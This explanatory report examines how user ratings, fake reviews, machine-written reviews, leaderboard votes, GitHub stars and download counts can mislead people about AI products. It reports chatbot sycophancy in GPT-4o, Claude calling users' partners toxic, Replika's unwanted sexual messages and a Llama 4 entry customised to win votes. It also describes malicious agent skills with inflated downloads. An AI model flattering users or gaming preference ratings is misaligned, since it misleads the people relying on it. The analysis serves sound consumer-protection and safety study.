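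Users can be unreliable about the details, though. One remembered the April version of GPT-4o as objective and said it became sycophantic after May, which is hard to reconcile with OpenAI's account of a flattering update in late April.

The study doesn't contradict the experiments. The researchers searched for words related to flattery, so they found people who had noticed it and can't say how many hadn't. Even these people were divided. By a crude word count, about 9.5% of the discussion was negative about sycophancy or similar behaviour and about 10% was positive.

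About 8% of the discussion concerned instructions that users had written to make ChatGPT less flattering, such as telling it to challenge faulty reasoning. Other critics learned to skip the compliments, switched to a rival or stopped discussing personal matters with AI. These are sensible ways to protect oneself, but they don't help people who use the default version. That version may even get better ratings without its sharpest critics.

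### When companies take something away

A company that removes a harmful feature can face protests as well as bad reviews if users like the feature. In an early example, the company behind Replika removed erotic role-play from the app in February 2023, around the time of the Italian order against it. Many users had treated their chatbot as a romantic partner, and they described the change as a bereavement. Moderators of Replika's main Reddit forum posted links to suicide-prevention services. In March, the company restored the old behaviour for people who had joined before February, but not for newer users.

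Other Replika users had complained for years that the app sexually harassed them. Its sexual messages frightened people who hadn't asked for them, but users who had asked valued them as part of a relationship. An average rating combines these two groups, and the company's first solution treated them alike. Letting each user reliably refuse sexual messages would have protected the first group while harming the second much less.

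GPT-4o is a less clear case, because OpenAI didn't present its withdrawal as a safety measure. The company removed the model from ChatGPT in August 2025, when it launched GPT-5. The ChatGPT forum on Reddit filled with complaints almost immediately, as Platformer's *Three big lessons from the GPT-5 backlash* describes. Some people had lost a tool they relied on for work, and others missed a companion. OpenAI gave in within 24 hours and restored GPT-4o for paying customers, according to Techzine's *OpenAI to kill off GPT-4o, along with other legacy models*.

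On 29 January 2026, OpenAI (2026) announced that it would retire the model for good on 13 February. *OpenAI is retiring GPT-4o and three other legacy models tomorrow* (The Decoder, 2026) reported that only 0.1% of users still chose it on a given day. That percentage is low partly because it covers everyone who used ChatGPT, including people on free accounts, who hadn't got the model back. ChatGPT has hundreds of millions of users, so 0.1% could still be hundreds of thousands of people, and the figure doesn't show that the protests were trivial.

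Some of them organised as the #keep4o movement. In the *#keep4o Community Press Release* (2026), campaigners called the retirement a "calculated breach of trust" and accused OpenAI of breaking a promise to give users plenty of notice, saying it gave them 15 days. Researchers who analysed 1,482 social media posts from the campaign found that about 27% expressed emotional attachment to the model and about 13% mentioned relying on it for work. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) reports in *Panicked about losing GPT-4o, some ChatGPT users are building DIY versions* that other users started building their own versions. If a company withdraws a model to protect people, some of those most attached to it may move to a substitute that nobody monitors.

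According to ITPro, OpenAI said that feedback about GPT-4o had shaped the personality of GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 and led to more ways to customise ChatGPT's answers. Users had said they liked GPT-4o's warmth, which a company can provide without praising bad ideas. But a request to bring back GPT-4o doesn't show whether the user misses the warmth or the praise.

Character.AI's restrictions had a clearer safety purpose. In late 2025, after lawsuits over the deaths of young users, the company phased out open-ended conversations with its characters for under-18s, starting with a two-hour daily limit that it reduced over several weeks. Some users complained in App Store reviews, but the app's average rating there was still high about six months later. That average is weak evidence of how the excluded teenagers felt, since many had probably stopped using the app and older ratings still counted.

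Users' objections to such changes deserve serious attention. A lonely person who talks to a chatbot every evening may suffer when it disappears or suddenly turns cold, whether or not the relationship was good for them. That harm is easy to notice and trace to the company's decision, so many users report it. But people don't report harms that a restriction prevented, such as a delusion they never developed, so a company that compared the number of complaints before and after a restriction would tend to underestimate its benefits.

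Gradual changes and proper notice can reduce the damage. Separating new users from existing ones, as Replika eventually did, can also help, because new users can't grieve for a feature they never had.

### Who may decide that a satisfied user is harmed

It can seem arrogant for a researcher or a company to overrule someone who is happy with a product. In the Reddit discussions, one person was troubled that a woman going through a divorce had found ChatGPT helpful as a therapist, although it only flattered and never challenged her. Another replied that outsiders didn't know her inner experience, and that the validation had clearly done her good. Noshin and colleagues found people who said ChatGPT's support had helped them recognise abuse or get through a crisis. A self-described mental health practitioner defended GPT-4o's style as healing. The researchers conclude that removing sycophancy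 entirely may be a mistake.

Sharma and colleagues try to avoid imposing their own values by defining harm in terms of the user's values. A conversation seldom reveals what those are, so a language model had to make the judgment. Such judgments can be debatable. In one of the study's invented test conversations, a user with a work deadline and a pile of laundry hasn't eaten by one o'clock, can't think straight and asks the chatbot to decide what to do. One reply tells the user to eat immediately, rest for ten minutes and then work for 45. Another gives much the same advice but leaves the decision to the user. The researchers class the first reply as supporting disempowerment, but many people would prefer it, and it is hard to see how it would harm them.

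Outsiders have a stronger case for overruling users' judgement when a belief is false. People who think their neighbours are spying on them want to know whether it is true, so a chatbot that wrongly confirms it fails them by their own standards, even if they are grateful. The case for overruling children is also stronger, which is one reason limits on minors are easier to defend than limits on adults.

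For the many cases in between, a company could still let users judge but ask them about their lives instead of the chatbot. In the three-week experiment, the participants themselves gave the flattering chatbot high marks and their social lives slightly lower ones. A company could ask a random sample of users a month later whether they regretted a message they had sent or a decision they had made, and compare their answers with those of people who had used a less flattering version. This method wouldn't need a theory of how people ought to live, but it would still miss anyone who remained convinced of a false belief.

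A user's approval also doesn't show whether a conversation harmed somebody else. Claude sometimes told people that their partner was toxic or a narcissist after hearing one side of the story. If a chatbot persuades someone that they were right in a quarrel when they weren't, the friend who never gets an apology is harmed too but can't rate the conversation.

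## How common fake reviews are and what they do to ratings

Unlike a sincere five-star rating for a flattering chatbot, a fake review doesn't reflect a real user's experience, because someone paid for it, invented it or had a machine write it. In 2025, Apple blocked nearly 195 million ratings and reviews that it considered fraudulent, about 15% of the 1.3 billion it processed (Apple, *The App Store stopped over $2.2 billion in potentially fraudulent transactions*, 2026).

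The 15% isn't the share of fakes that shoppers see, since the blocked reviews never appeared. How many got through depends on how good Apple's filters are. Suppose everything they blocked was fake. If they caught 90% of all fakes, about 22 million got through and made up 2% of the ratings and reviews that appeared. If they caught only half, 195 million got through, or 18%. (Both detection rates are invented.)

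### Why the published figures disagree

Other platforms also mostly count the fake reviews they catch. Google reports the spam it blocked on Google Play, and Amazon reports the suspected fake reviews it kept out of its shop. Trustpilot (2026), a site where customers review businesses, counts the fake reviews it removed, and NewsIreland.EU's *Trustpilot removes 7.8 million fake reviews* (2026) gives their share of the total. Watson, Matherly and Kirmani (2026) cite removal rates for Yelp and the travel site Tripadvisor.

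*Google Maps businesses lose 1.95% of new reviews in 7 days* (Rijo, 2026) describes a study of how many reviews disappear soon after publication. A 2023 study for the British government used a statistical model to estimate how many published product reviews were likely to be fake.

| Source | What it counts | Figure |
|---|---|---|
| Apple, 2025 | App Store ratings and reviews blocked | nearly 195 million (15%) |
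| Google, 2025 | Google Play ratings and reviews blocked | 160 million |
| Amazon, 2024 | Suspected fakes blocked | more than 275 million |
| Trustpilot, 2025 | Fake reviews removed | 7.8 million (more than 10%) |
| Yelp and Tripadvisor, typical year | Submitted reviews removed | up to 9% |
| Google Maps, 2026 | New reviews gone within a week | 1.95% |
| British government study, 2023 | Likely fakes among published reviews in three product categories | 11–15% |

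These figures don't show which platforms have the most fake reviews, because a platform with better filters reports more of them. Trustpilot removed 4.5 million fake reviews in 2024, according to TechInformed. That was 73% more than the year before, but the increase could be due to more fraud, better detection or more reviews overall.

The counts also leave out the fake reviews that the filters missed. The British consumer group Which? invented a business and bought reviews for it. Within three weeks, the business had 19 five-star reviews on Trustpilot, including one that said in French that both the company and its reviews were fake. Its score was 4.6, compared with an average of 3.6 for its category.

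The most quoted figure is that about 30% of online reviews are fake. Watson and colleagues repeat it as an industry estimate, alongside the much lower removal rates for Yelp and Tripadvisor. A similar number dates back to at least 2012, when the computer scientist Bing Liu estimated in *The New York Times* that about a third of all online consumer reviews were fake, which was an expert's guess rather than a count. Later versions may have other origins, but measuring the share for the whole internet would require a random sample of reviews from many sites and a way to check whether each writer had used the product, and no such study seems to exist.

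Companies that sell fake-review detectors have published even higher figures. Fakespot, for example, judged 42% of the Amazon reviews it analysed in 2020 to be unreliable. But a detector can produce a high figure by wrongly flagging genuine reviews. If 10% of reviews are fake, and a detector catches 80% of those but also flags a quarter of the genuine ones, it will flag about 30% of all reviews, and about three-quarters of the flagged reviews will be genuine.

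### Watching sellers buy reviews

*The Market for Fake Reviews* (He, Hollenbeck and Proserpio, 2022) observed Amazon sellers recruiting reviewers in private Facebook groups, so it did not have to rely on detecting fake reviews. The groups had about 16,000 members each. A recruit bought the product, posted a five-star review and got a refund through PayPal. For about 15% of the products, sellers also paid a commission, which averaged $6.24.

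Research assistants joined these groups and identified about 1,500 products between October 2019 and June 2020. The researchers then tracked the reviews, prices and sales ranks of these products and their competitors on Amazon. *Five Stars Only* (Osborne, 2026), a report for the Canadian Anti-Monopoly Project, describes sellers still openly seeking fake Amazon and Google reviews, often through Facebook.

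Amazon labelled the recruits' reviews "verified purchase" because the recruits had bought the product. Apple's rule that only people who have downloaded an app can review it has the same weakness, and a free chatbot costs nothing to download. 9to5Mac's *‘Obvious’ App Store ratings fraud going undetected by Apple, says StopTheMadness developer* mentions Chinese companies that rent out large collections of iPhones for downloading apps and giving them five stars.

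After recruitment began, the average of each week's new ratings rose from 4.3 to a peak of about 4.5 stars, and the number of new reviews nearly doubled. The overall average rose by less because it still included older ratings. The improvement began to fade after about two weeks.

Sellers often cut prices and advertised more while they were buying reviews, so higher sales alone wouldn't prove that the fakes worked. But in March 2020 Amazon deleted an unusually large number of reviews. Sellers who happened to buy fakes just before or during the purge got little benefit from them, so these sellers made a useful comparison group. In *Exploiting Social Media for Fake Reviews*, a shorter account of the research, He and colleagues estimate that fakes improved a product's sales rank by about 16%.

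Amazon eventually caught many of the fakes, but slowly. Proserpio says in *Study examines the impact of fake online reviews on sales* (2022) that it deleted roughly half of these products' reviews, after an average of more than 100 days. Half of the recruitment campaigns lasted six days or less, so sellers could make their extra sales long before the deletions. If people relied on ratings to spot a dangerous AI app, a correction after three months would also be too late for most of those who downloaded it.

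### What happened when the buying stopped

Some economists had argued that buying reviews could be harmless. The maker of an excellent new product might buy reviews to get noticed, just as it might buy advertising. Real customers would then like the product and keep its rating high.

He and colleagues found the opposite. In the eight weeks after recruitment stopped, the average weekly rating fell from 4.4 to 4.1 stars, and the share of one-star reviews rose by about 70%. Products that had been on Amazon for less than 60 days did worst, with one-star reviews making up more than 20% of their ratings two months later.

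Part of this change was inevitable, since one-star reviews become a larger share of the total when fake five-star reviews stop arriving. But ratings also fell below their level before the observed buying began, which suggests that the extra customers were disappointed with the products. That comparison is imperfect, because some sellers may have bought reviews earlier without the researchers noticing.

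There is good evidence that sellers who bought fake reviews mostly sold poor products, but it concerns quality as customers judged it and doesn't show that the products were dangerous. A developer might buy fake reviews for an AI companion that is dull but harmless, and the developer of a dangerous one might not need to buy any because its users like it so much.

### Misinformation and mistrust

Fake reviews also affect honest sellers. *Misinformation and Mistrust* (Gandhi, Hollenbeck and Li, 2025) distinguishes the harm of misinformation, which leads shoppers to overestimate products with bought reviews, from the harm of mistrust, which leads them to discount all high ratings, including honest ones.

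Suppose a rating implies that 90% of customers love a product, but a shopper thinks there is a 40% chance that the seller bought reviews. If so, the shopper would expect only 50% of customers to love it. The shopper's overall estimate is:

**0.4 × 50% + 0.6 × 90% = 74%**

An honest product that 90% of customers love therefore looks like one that 74% love, even though its seller did nothing wrong. (These numbers are invented.)

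The December 2024 draft of the paper covers products whose sellers bought reviews. It estimates that people who had given five stars to several such products wrote 47% of the average product's five-star reviews. Removing these suspected fakes lowered ratings by an average of 0.7 stars. This drop is much larger than the rise of about 0.2 stars that He and colleagues saw, probably because the removal covered fakes from the product's whole history and not just from one campaign.

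Shoppers knew that some sellers buy reviews but couldn't tell which ones did. In an experiment, 401 people looked at Amazon product pages and estimated the chance that each seller had bought reviews, with more money for more accurate estimates. Their average estimate was 42% for products with bought reviews and 39% for products without them. In a smaller experiment that also let people read the reviews, those who read them gave almost identical estimates for the two groups, 35.2% and 34.8%.

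These people had a few pages to look at, whereas a store can check which accounts review the same products. A program that used such connections, along with other data, correctly classified 86% of products in tests. To judge whether several harm reports are genuine, an investigator would probably learn more from the store's account records than from the reviews' wording.

(About 19% of products in the study's data had bought reviews. That isn't an estimate for Amazon as a whole, because the researchers built the sample around known buyers and their competitors.)

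Gandhi and colleagues then used a market model to estimate how much each harm costs shoppers. The table shows the draft's estimates of the change in consumer welfare (the value shoppers get from their purchases minus what they pay) compared with a market that has no fake reviews and full trust.

| Situation | If prices stay the same | If sellers adjust prices |
|---|---|---|
| Fake reviews, but shoppers trust every rating | −0.73% | −0.79% |
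| No fake reviews, but shoppers remain suspicious | −0.04% | +0.15% |
| Fake reviews and suspicious shoppers | −0.78% | −0.68% |

Misinformation causes nearly all the harm. Mistrust also leads to mistakes, but it makes good products harder to distinguish, so sellers have to compete more on price. In the draft, this left shoppers slightly better off when mistrust was the only problem. The more cautious conclusion in the 2025 version is that price competition largely offsets the harm from mistrust.

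The combined loss for the average shopper was about 15 cents in the draft's results, but 24 cents in its introduction. *The Impact of Fake Reviews on Demand and Welfare* (Akesson, Hahn and colleagues, 2023) found a much larger loss of about 12 cents for every dollar spent. Its experiment measured how fake reviews changed people's choices, but didn't account for how sellers across the market might respond. Teaching people about fake reviews reduced the loss by 44%.

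The figures don't apply directly to AI apps. Many chatbots are free to download, so mistrust of reviews may not lead to much price competition that would compensate users. The model also leaves out injuries. A shopper who buys a disappointing kettle because of fake reviews loses a few dollars, but someone who chooses a symptom checker because of them could delay treatment for a serious illness.

Platforms have mixed incentives to clean up their ratings. UCLA Anderson Review's *How Fake Customer Reviews on Amazon Distort Markets* reports that fake reviews increased dishonest sellers' unit sales by 27.2% and reduced honest sellers' by 4.4%. Amazon earns commission on both groups' sales. The 2024 draft concluded that Amazon gained slightly from fake reviews, while the 2025 version concludes that they ultimately harm it. But quietly deleting them would reduce Amazon's revenue in the short run,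 because it would lose the inflated sales without winning back shoppers' trust. The most profitable policy would be to advertise strict enforcement while removing just enough fake reviews to make the claim believable.

### Fake praise and buried warnings

Suppose an AI app has 100 honest reviews averaging 3.2 stars, and its developer buys 60 five-star reviews. The new average is:

**(100 × 3.2 + 60 × 5) / 160 = 3.875**

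The store displays 3.9, which makes a mediocre app look fairly good. Raising the average to 4.5 would take 260 fake five-star reviews, because each one raises it less than the one before.

If five of the 100 honest reviews described the same dangerous medical advice, anyone who searched for them would find them as easily as before, however much fake praise had raised the average rating. Fake praise is therefore much more damaging to people who rely on star ratings than to people who search the text for harm reports.

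Bought praise can still make the reports harder to find. They now make up 3.1% of the reviews instead of 5%, and a shopper who reads the first ten may see none of them. Like reviews prompted from satisfied users, bought praise can also lower the app's proportional reporting ratio, but an analyst who investigates after three similar reports would still do so.

Automatic summaries could make the five warnings even harder to find. *AI Summary Overrepresents Fake Reviews*, a working paper about Amazon, argues that the shop's AI-written summaries lean towards the opinions in fake reviews. A shopper who read only the summary might never learn of the warnings.

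### Fake complaints and false alarms

Fake complaints cause a different problem, because a search for reports of harm can work as intended and still find false ones. For example, three people working for a rival could each claim that a chatbot had recommended the same overdose, and an investigator would have to take them seriously.

In 2016, Apple removed a developer's apps after finding nearly 1,000 fraudulent reviews, some praising his own apps and others criticising competitors' (MacRumors, 2016). Google says it prevented an average drop of half a star for apps targeted by review bombing, in which many people post negative ratings in a short time.

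Lowering a good rating takes far fewer reviews than raising one by the same amount. An app with 1,000 reviews averaging 4.7 would fall to 4.2 after about 156 one-star reviews, while an app with 1,000 reviews averaging 4.2 would need about 1,667 five-star reviews to reach 4.7. Yet Gandhi and colleagues found that attacking a competitor on Amazon is usually far less profitable than praising one's own product. The attacker has to pay full price for the competitor's product, and many of the customers driven away buy from sellers other than the attacker. The first deterrent doesn't apply if the competitor's app is free.

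Filters that protect ratings from attacks can also remove real warnings. If a faulty update made a chatbot give dangerous advice to thousands of people, many might post one-star reviews the next day, and the burst could look like review bombing. Even if only one in a thousand of the roughly 195 million reviews and ratings Apple blocked in 2025 was genuine, it blocked about 195,000 honest opinions.

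The reviews Amazon deleted had higher average ratings than those it kept, so it seems to have removed mostly praise. That is fairly reassuring, but a store could reduce the risk of losing real warnings by keeping suspicious reviews out of the average and still letting safety staff search them for descriptions of harm. Staff would spend some time on false alarms, but deleting a real warning could leave a dangerous fault in place.

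### The TabControl complaint

In August 2026, the developer Jeff Johnson accused Apple of overlooking obvious fraud in its Mac App Store. His example was TabControl Extension, a Safari browser add-on that had reached number 12 on the list of paid extensions. *TabControl Scam and the App Review Queue* (Tsai, 2026) collects Johnson's posts and other developers' reactions.

News coverage called this ratings fraud, but the false rating of "4.9 out of 5" stars appeared in a picture on the store listing, apparently made with AI, and was not the rating Apple had calculated. The developer's website also displayed glowing reviews that weren't in the American store, some dated before the extension's release. Apple could have caught the false rating by comparing the picture with its own records, but a filter that checks submitted reviews would not have detected it.

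After the publicity, the developer removed the reviews from the website and later replaced the picture. Apple approved the change and left the extension in the store.

Johnson's second example was an authenticator app, which people use to log in securely. Of its 59 written reviews, 54 gave it one star, three gave it two stars and two gave it five stars, an average of 1.2. Yet its overall rating was 4.1. Johnson implied that the developer had faked the ratings. If the genuine ratings also averaged 1.2, about three-quarters of all the ratings would have to be fake five-star ratings.

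Fraud is a plausible explanation for the gap, but not the only one. Users can tap five stars in a few seconds when an app prompts them, while angry users have more reason to write something. Either way, a shopper who looked only at the 4.1 rating would have missed 54 complaints on the same page. A store could easily look for apps with such a large gap and have someone read their reviews.

### Laws against fake reviews

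In the United States, an FTC rule that took effect in October 2024 bans buying and selling fake reviews. Penalties can reach almost $52,000 per violation, according to UCLA Anderson Review. The rule also bans businesses from using intimidation or unfounded legal threats to suppress negative reviews. This second ban may do more for safety than the ban on fake praise because it protects complaints.

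Britain's ban on fake reviews took effect in April 2025 under the Digital Markets, Competition and Consumers Act. It goes further than the American rule by requiring sites that publish reviews to take reasonable steps against fakes. The Competition and Markets Authority, which enforces the ban, can fine companies up to 10% of their worldwide turnover without going to court.

Early enforcement relied heavily on promises and warnings. In 2025, Google and Amazon each gave the British regulator formal commitments to act against fake reviews and the businesses that benefit from them, and in December the FTC warned ten companies that they might be breaking its rule. Platforms have also gone to court, and Amazon says its legal actions in 2025 shut down more than 100 websites that tried to facilitate fake reviews and scams.

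## Machine-written reviews and manipulated rankings of AI products

Amazon sellers who bought fake reviews had to find a willing customer, refund the purchase and sometimes pay a commission. A language model can write the text in seconds for almost nothing. It can also make every review different, so nobody can find the fakes by searching for repeated phrases, and it could maintain hundreds of invented reviewers, each with a distinct style and history. There is good evidence that the text is convincing, but the evidence on how many such reviews the public sees is much weaker and comes mostly from companies that sell detection software.

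### Telling real reviews from machine-written ones

Meng, Harvey and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models as 'Hidden Persuaders'*, took 25 Amazon reviews of home and kitchen products and had OpenAI's o1 model write 25 more in the same casual style. They asked 288 British adults to judge all 50. The participants were right 50.8% of the time, about the same as chance, and more confident participants did no better. Seven leading language models from early 2025 judged the same reviews three times each and caught only 9% of the fakes on average. The table shows the results for people and three of the models.

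| Judge | Real reviews judged real | Machine-written reviews judged fake |
|---|---|---|
| 288 people | 65.8% | 35.8% |
| ChatGPT-o1 | 100% | 1.3% |
| Grok-3 | 100% | 0% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 38.7% | 30.7% |

ChatGPT-o1 wrote the fake reviews but identified only one as fake in 75 attempts. DeepSeek-R1 caught nearly as many fakes as people did, but only because it labelled most reviews as fake, including most of the real ones.

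If 10% of an app's reviews were machine-written and a moderator judged reviews as accurately as these people did, about 10.4% of the reviews the moderator removed would be machine-written, compared with 10% if reviews were removed at random. The moderator would also remove a third of the genuine harm reports.

People were more suspicious of glowing reviews than of critical ones, so fake praise was easier to spot than fake complaints. Readers are therefore more likely to believe an invented story about a rival chatbot's dangerous medical advice than invented five-star praise. But they are also less likely to dismiss a genuine complaint as fake.

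The experiment used only 25 fake reviews, all from one model, and newer models may be better at both writing and detecting them. Meng and colleagues also had to assume that the Amazon reviews they used were genuine, though sellers may have bought some of them.

### Why a nearly perfect detector can fail

A program trained specifically for the task can do much better than a general chatbot, at least on familiar text. Schäfer, Mofreh and Steinebach (2026), in *Ghostwriters of the Marketplace*, used six language models to generate 78,000 reviews of businesses and Google services. They varied the writing style, the rating and the tone, of which they used 117. A detector trained on this collection achieved an F1 score of 99.98% on reviews from the same collection that it hadn't seen before. F1 combines sensitivity and precision into one number:

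**F1 = 2 × precision × sensitivity / (precision + sensitivity)**

Detection performance dropped on RAID, an outside benchmark of machine-written text that includes Reddit posts, news and film reviews. Real use is more likely to resemble this kind of test, because whoever writes the fakes chooses the model and instructions, and can change both when a store starts catching them.

Even a moderate drop can make a detector much less useful. Suppose a store receives a million reviews, of which 50,000 are machine-written. (All the rates below are invented.)

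| | Familiar text | Unfamiliar text |
|---|---|---|
| Machine-written reviews caught | 99.9% | 70% |
| Human reviews wrongly flagged | 0.1% | 3% |
| Correct alarms | 49,950 | 35,000 |
| False alarms | 950 | 28,500 |
| Precision | 98% | 55% |

The store could reasonably delete every review the first detector flagged. Doing the same with the second would delete 28,500 human-written reviews. Short texts are also harder to classify, according to research described in ABC News' *The internet is rife with fake reviews. Will AI make it worse?*, and most reviews are short.

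A review that a detector correctly flags as machine-written may still be genuine, so the flag alone may not justify deleting it. Some people who aren't native English speakers use AI to describe their own experiences accurately. Amazon and Trustpilot told ABC News that they allow this if the experience is genuine, while Yelp requires reviewers to write their own text. Amazon and Trustpilot's rule seems better for detecting harm, because someone who has had a frightening experience with a chatbot and struggles to describe it in English might well ask another chatbot for help writing the review.

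### Evidence that doesn't depend on wording

If a store can't tell from the text whether a reviewer is real, it has to look at what the reviewer has done. Meng and colleagues conclude that review systems are vulnerable to automated fraud unless they can reliably verify purchases. Verification would stop fake reviews from accounts that never bought the product, but not from recruited reviewers like those on Amazon, who did buy it. For an AI app, a record that the reviewer had used it for a few weeks would be stronger evidence than a download.

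Account history and timing can help reveal fake ratings even when there is no review text. On GitHub, the main website for sharing code, people can star a project to bookmark it or show approval. *Six Million (Suspected) Fake Stars on GitHub* (He, Kapravelos and colleagues, 2024) looked for accounts that starred a single project and then did almost nothing else, and for groups of accounts that repeatedly starred the same projects within the same 30 days. When tested on a known campaign to spread malware, this method found 81% of the projects and 76% of the accounts involved.

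Campaigns can fake behaviour too, but this takes more work than faking text. About 15% of the accounts in suspected campaigns had a more realistic mix of activity, such as publishing code. Researchers who examined a sample sometimes couldn't tell whether a real person was behind the account. A language model could presumably make such accounts easier to maintain.

Stores have better evidence than outside researchers. For instance, they can see whether 40 reviewers share a phone or an internet address. Amazon has also said that outsiders lack the data that reveals patterns of abuse. Without that data, outsiders can't easily check whether a store's decisions are right.

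A burst of harm reports could come from a faulty update or an organised attack. Genuine victims would normally have different phones and years of unrelated activity on their accounts, and they wouldn't all have reviewed the same obscure apps.

### Fake reviews for malicious apps

*Generative AI is accelerating the spread of fake reviews and malicious apps* (Lazzaro, 2024) reported that DoubleVerify, a company that sells fraud detection, had found tens of thousands of machine-written reviews supporting thousands of malicious apps in Apple's and Google's stores and on smart TVs. The number of apps with such reviews had more than tripled since the same period of 2023.

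DoubleVerify has a commercial interest in making fraud look common, and better detection could explain part of the increase. It also found some of the fakes because a few contained the phrase "I am a language model" and others repeated the same wording across many reviews, and better-written fakes would have been harder to count.

Still, these apps harmed people, and the fake reviews helped persuade people to install them. Some secretly played audio in the background to collect advertising money, which drained the phone's battery and used up its data allowance. Complaints about battery drain could have been the only visible sign of this malware, but a safety team might reasonably dismiss them as trivial.

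The Transparency Company, which detects fake reviews, examined 73 million reviews of home, legal and medical services in 2024. According to ABC News, it judged nearly 14% of them likely to be fake, and was highly confident that 2.3 million were at least partly machine-written. Even if all of those were fake, they would make up less than a quarter of the suspected fakes. By this estimate, most of the suspected fakes were written without AI, or with AI that the company couldn't detect.

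### The case against Rytr

In September 2024, the US Federal Trade Commission accused Rytr, an AI writing service, of giving customers the means to deceive people with machine-written reviews. Rytr's review tool turned very little input into detailed reviews with specific claims the customer hadn't supplied. Some subscribers had generated tens of thousands of reviews, according to the law firm Hogan Lovells. Rytr settled in December 2024 by accepting an order that banned it from offering a review generator.

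A year later, the FTC, by then under new leadership, voted 2–0 to cancel the order. Bloomberg Law's *FTC Vacates Order Limiting AI Tool for Holding Back Innovation* (2025) dates the announcement to 22 December 2025. The decision followed a White House plan that told the agency to review orders that unduly burdened AI innovation. In its *Order Reopening and Setting Aside Order*, the FTC also argued that the original complaint hadn't alleged that anyone had published the reviews, or that Rytr knew customers were using them to deceive people. It added that the tool had a legitimate use, because customers could ask for a first draft and then edit it.

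The lack of evidence that the reviews were published is a real weakness in the case for the order. The argument about legitimate use is less convincing for the heaviest users, since nobody has tens of thousands of genuine experiences to review. Even so, cancelling the order probably made little difference to the number of fake reviews, because anyone can ask a general-purpose chatbot to write one. The FTC's ban on buying and selling fake reviews, which explicitly covers machine-written ones, remains a more promising approach.

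### Votes on chatbots

AI products also have public scores of their own. The best-known is probably the chatbot ranking on Arena, a website formerly called Chatbot Arena and then LMArena. A user asks a question, sees answers from two unnamed models and votes for the better one. Arena then uses all the votes to give each model a score. If two models have scores a and b, the expected chance that the first wins is:

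**P(first model wins) = 1 / (1 + 10^((b − a)/400))**

A lead of 70 points corresponds to winning about 60% of the votes. Each score depends on the strength of the model's opponents, so a vote between two models can slightly change the position of a third.

Several teams have tested how easily dishonest voters could change the ranking, using simulations based on old votes to avoid disturbing the real one. *Exploring and Mitigating Adversarial Manipulation of Voting-Based Leaderboards* (2025) showed that the model behind an answer could be identified with more than 95% accuracy, so hiding the names gave little protection. Moving a model from second place to first took 696 dishonest votes, and from fifth to first took 3,127. The second attack also required about 206,000 questions, because the model appeared in only a small share of the comparisons. *Improving Your Model Ranking on Chatbot Arena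 by Vote Rigging* (Min, Pang and colleagues, 2025) found a more efficient strategy that could raise a model's rank with only hundreds of votes.

Fleisig, Baumann and colleagues (2026), in *Leaderboard Hacking*, tested three kinds of manipulation on more than 100,000 votes for 55 models: dishonest votes, questions chosen to suit one model, and extra entries that changed the competition. Each could lift a model by up to 15 to 20 places, and all three together by up to 45. Gains of two or three places typically required fewer than 2,000 dishonest votes.

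These results show that the ranking method is vulnerable, but not that anyone has exploited it on this scale. Arena has collected millions of votes, so the same number of dishonest votes would have less effect on the real site. It also has defences that the simulations left out. Its operators already limited how quickly people could vote and tried to block bots, and after the researchers warned them in 2024, they began adding logins and more bot checks. At the time, they knew of no attempts to manipulate the ranking.

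Companies can also improve their scores without dishonest votes. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025) found that Meta privately tested 27 versions of its models on Arena before releasing Llama 4. A company that tests many versions and publishes only the best result benefits from luck. If 27 equally good versions had scores that varied randomly by about six points, the highest-scoring one would look about 12 points better than it was.

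Arena replied that the study exaggerated the problem. It estimated that 50 private tests would raise a score by only about 11 points after 3,000 votes, and that the advantage would disappear as new votes arrived. Eleven extra points would give a model about 51.6% of the votes against an equally good one, so an advantage of this size matters mainly when models are nearly tied. Under the rules in Arena's *Live and Community-Driven AI Model Evaluation*, companies may still test several versions, but a privately tested model's score stays "preliminary" until enough people have voted on the public release.

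A bigger problem was that Meta's Llama 4 entry wasn't the version it released to the public. In a statement that Willison (2025) quotes, Arena said Meta should have made clear that it had customised the model "to optimize for human preference". Arena published more than 2,000 of the comparisons, added the public version and changed its policy. The aim of the customisation is the most worrying part for safety. Even an honest vote shows only which answer somebody preferred, and a company that wants to win votes has a reason to repeat OpenAI's mistake with GPT-4o, which became sycophantic partly because OpenAI trained it on users' approval.

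### Stars on AI projects

People who choose open-source AI tools often look at the tools' GitHub stars. A study by He, Kapravelos and colleagues found six million suspected fake stars given between July 2019 and December 2024. Fakes never made up more than about 1% of a month's stars, but in July 2024, about one in six of the projects that gained at least 50 stars that month showed signs of a fake-star campaign.

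By January 2025, 90% of the projects with suspected campaigns had disappeared from GitHub, compared with 5% of similar projects chosen at random. Their names suggest that most were malware posing as pirated software, game cheats or cryptocurrency tools. Among those still online that didn't look like spam or malware, AI projects were the largest group.

One of the malware projects had 111 stars, of which at least 109 were probably fake. In a comment on the same page, an apparent victim had warned that the software contained hidden malware. A developer misled by the stars could have avoided the malware by reading the comments.

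More recent figures for AI projects are harder to interpret. *Adoption and Ecosystem Health* (2026) flagged 27.7% of the stars on one popular tool for building AI agents, mostly because they came from accounts opened the same day they gave the star. A wave of enthusiastic newcomers could produce the same pattern, so the figure doesn't prove that anyone bought stars.

Fake stars also seem to have a limited effect. He, Kapravelos and colleagues found that they attracted real attention for less than two months and then became a liability. *Social Proof is in the Pudding* (2026), a field experiment that added stars to software projects, reports that the added stars had no impact on downloads. Fake popularity may matter more when it determines what people see. GitHub's ranking, however, kept all but 78 of the 18,617 projects with suspected fake-star campaigns off its list of trending projects.

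### Downloads of agent add-ons

ClawHub, the public catalogue of add-ons for OpenClaw, had a much less effective filter. OpenClaw is an open-source AI agent that became popular in early 2026. Its add-ons, called skills, tell the agent how to do tasks such as managing a calendar. Since the agent may have access to its owner's files, passwords and email, a malicious skill can do a lot of damage.

In January 2026, the security researcher Jamieson O'Reilly published a harmless skill for an AI agent that could have been a backdoor, and inflated its download count to more than 4,000. Developers in seven countries then installed the skill, according to the technology news site The Stack. Peter Steinberger, the agent's creator, replied that the agent was an unfinished hobby project and that most non-technical people shouldn't install it.

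Criminals have also inflated downloads and ratings so that malicious agent skills appeared above legitimate ones. *Towards Secure Agent Skills* (2026) describes one such campaign, which security researchers disclosed on 1 February. Within days, the researchers had linked at least 1,184 malicious skills to 12 accounts. The skills stole passwords and cryptocurrency wallet data.

By March, ClawHub had limited repeat downloads, but Silverfort found a way around the limits. Silverfort's *Hijacking trust* describes how the company's test skill reached the top of its category. Users' agents ran the skill about 3,900 times in six days, in more than 50 cities. ClawHub fixed the fault within 24 hours of Silverfort's report. Silverfort sells security software, but its test showed directly that people would install a skill whose popularity was faked.

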